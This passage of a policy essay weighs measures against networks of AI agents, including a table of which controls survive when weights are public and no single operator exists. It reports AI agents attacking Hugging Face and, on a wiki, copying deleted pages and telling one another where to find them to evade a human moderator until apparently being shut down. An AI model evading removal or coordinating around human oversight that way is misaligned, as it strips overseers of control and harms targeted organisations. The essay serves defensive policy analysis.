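Societal resilience means making a society better able to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, that includes patching software quickly, limiting what a stolen password can unlock, and watching for intrusions. These measures work even if defenders don't know which model the attacker is using, how much compute was used to train it, or how many machines are running it.

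After the attack, which had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. A network of agents can work at any hour, so a slow response gives it an advantage even if no single agent is especially skilled.

For biological weapons, resilience measures can focus on the materials. Goemans and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order and screen customers' requests. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to use suppliers with strong screening. These checks apply at a physical step, which thousands of extra agents can't bypass just by producing more plans.

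The main objection is that the burden falls on possible victims instead of the people who create the risk. Hugging Face had specialist staff and enough hardware to run a large model, while the wiki's volunteer moderator was left deleting pages. Small hospitals and local governments probably have resources closer to the moderator's. Governments could pay for shared monitoring and software repairs, but these take time. Axios reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for more sophisticated AI attacks.

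### Public weights and no single operator

The hardest case is a network that runs on published weights, on machines owned by many people, none of whom controls the whole network. The table shows how much of each measure would still work in that case.

| Measure | Once weights are public | If no single operator exists |
|---|---|---|
| Inference threshold | Works where a company hosts the model | No one is responsible for the total |
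| Cloud customer checks | Work for rented servers | Can identify individual renters |
| Chip registration | Works for registered chips | Can identify individual owners, but not the network |
| Rules for system builders | Work if the builder is known | Little effect if the scaffold is free |
| Regulation of companies | Covers the developer's future models | Little effect on the network |
| Agent identifiers | Work where websites require them | Can exclude some unidentified agents |
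| Conditions on release | Too late for that model | No direct effect |
| Export controls | Can restrict chips, not the weights | Slight effect on small owners |
| Societal resilience | Works | Works |

Resilience is the only measure that keeps most of its value in both situations. Cloud checks rank second, because the strongest open-weight models run much better on data-centre servers than on home computers. These checks would work better if cloud companies could share well-founded warnings about the same activity without disclosing all their customers' records. Targets could also share signs of an attack, since each may see only a small part of it.

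Closing the service that agents use to communicate is less dependable. When the DseWiki moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backup copies and told one another where to find them. The activity stopped only later, probably because OpenAI shut the agents down. If no operator could do this, defenders would have to cut off the network's access to machines, accounts and targets one at a time.

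Conditions on release come too late for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but they could still affect the models that later networks use. People can improve older models with better scaffolds and further training, but the experiments on teams suggest that a stronger base model often adds more. A government that wants to limit future networks therefore has more influence before developers publish the next strong model than afterwards.
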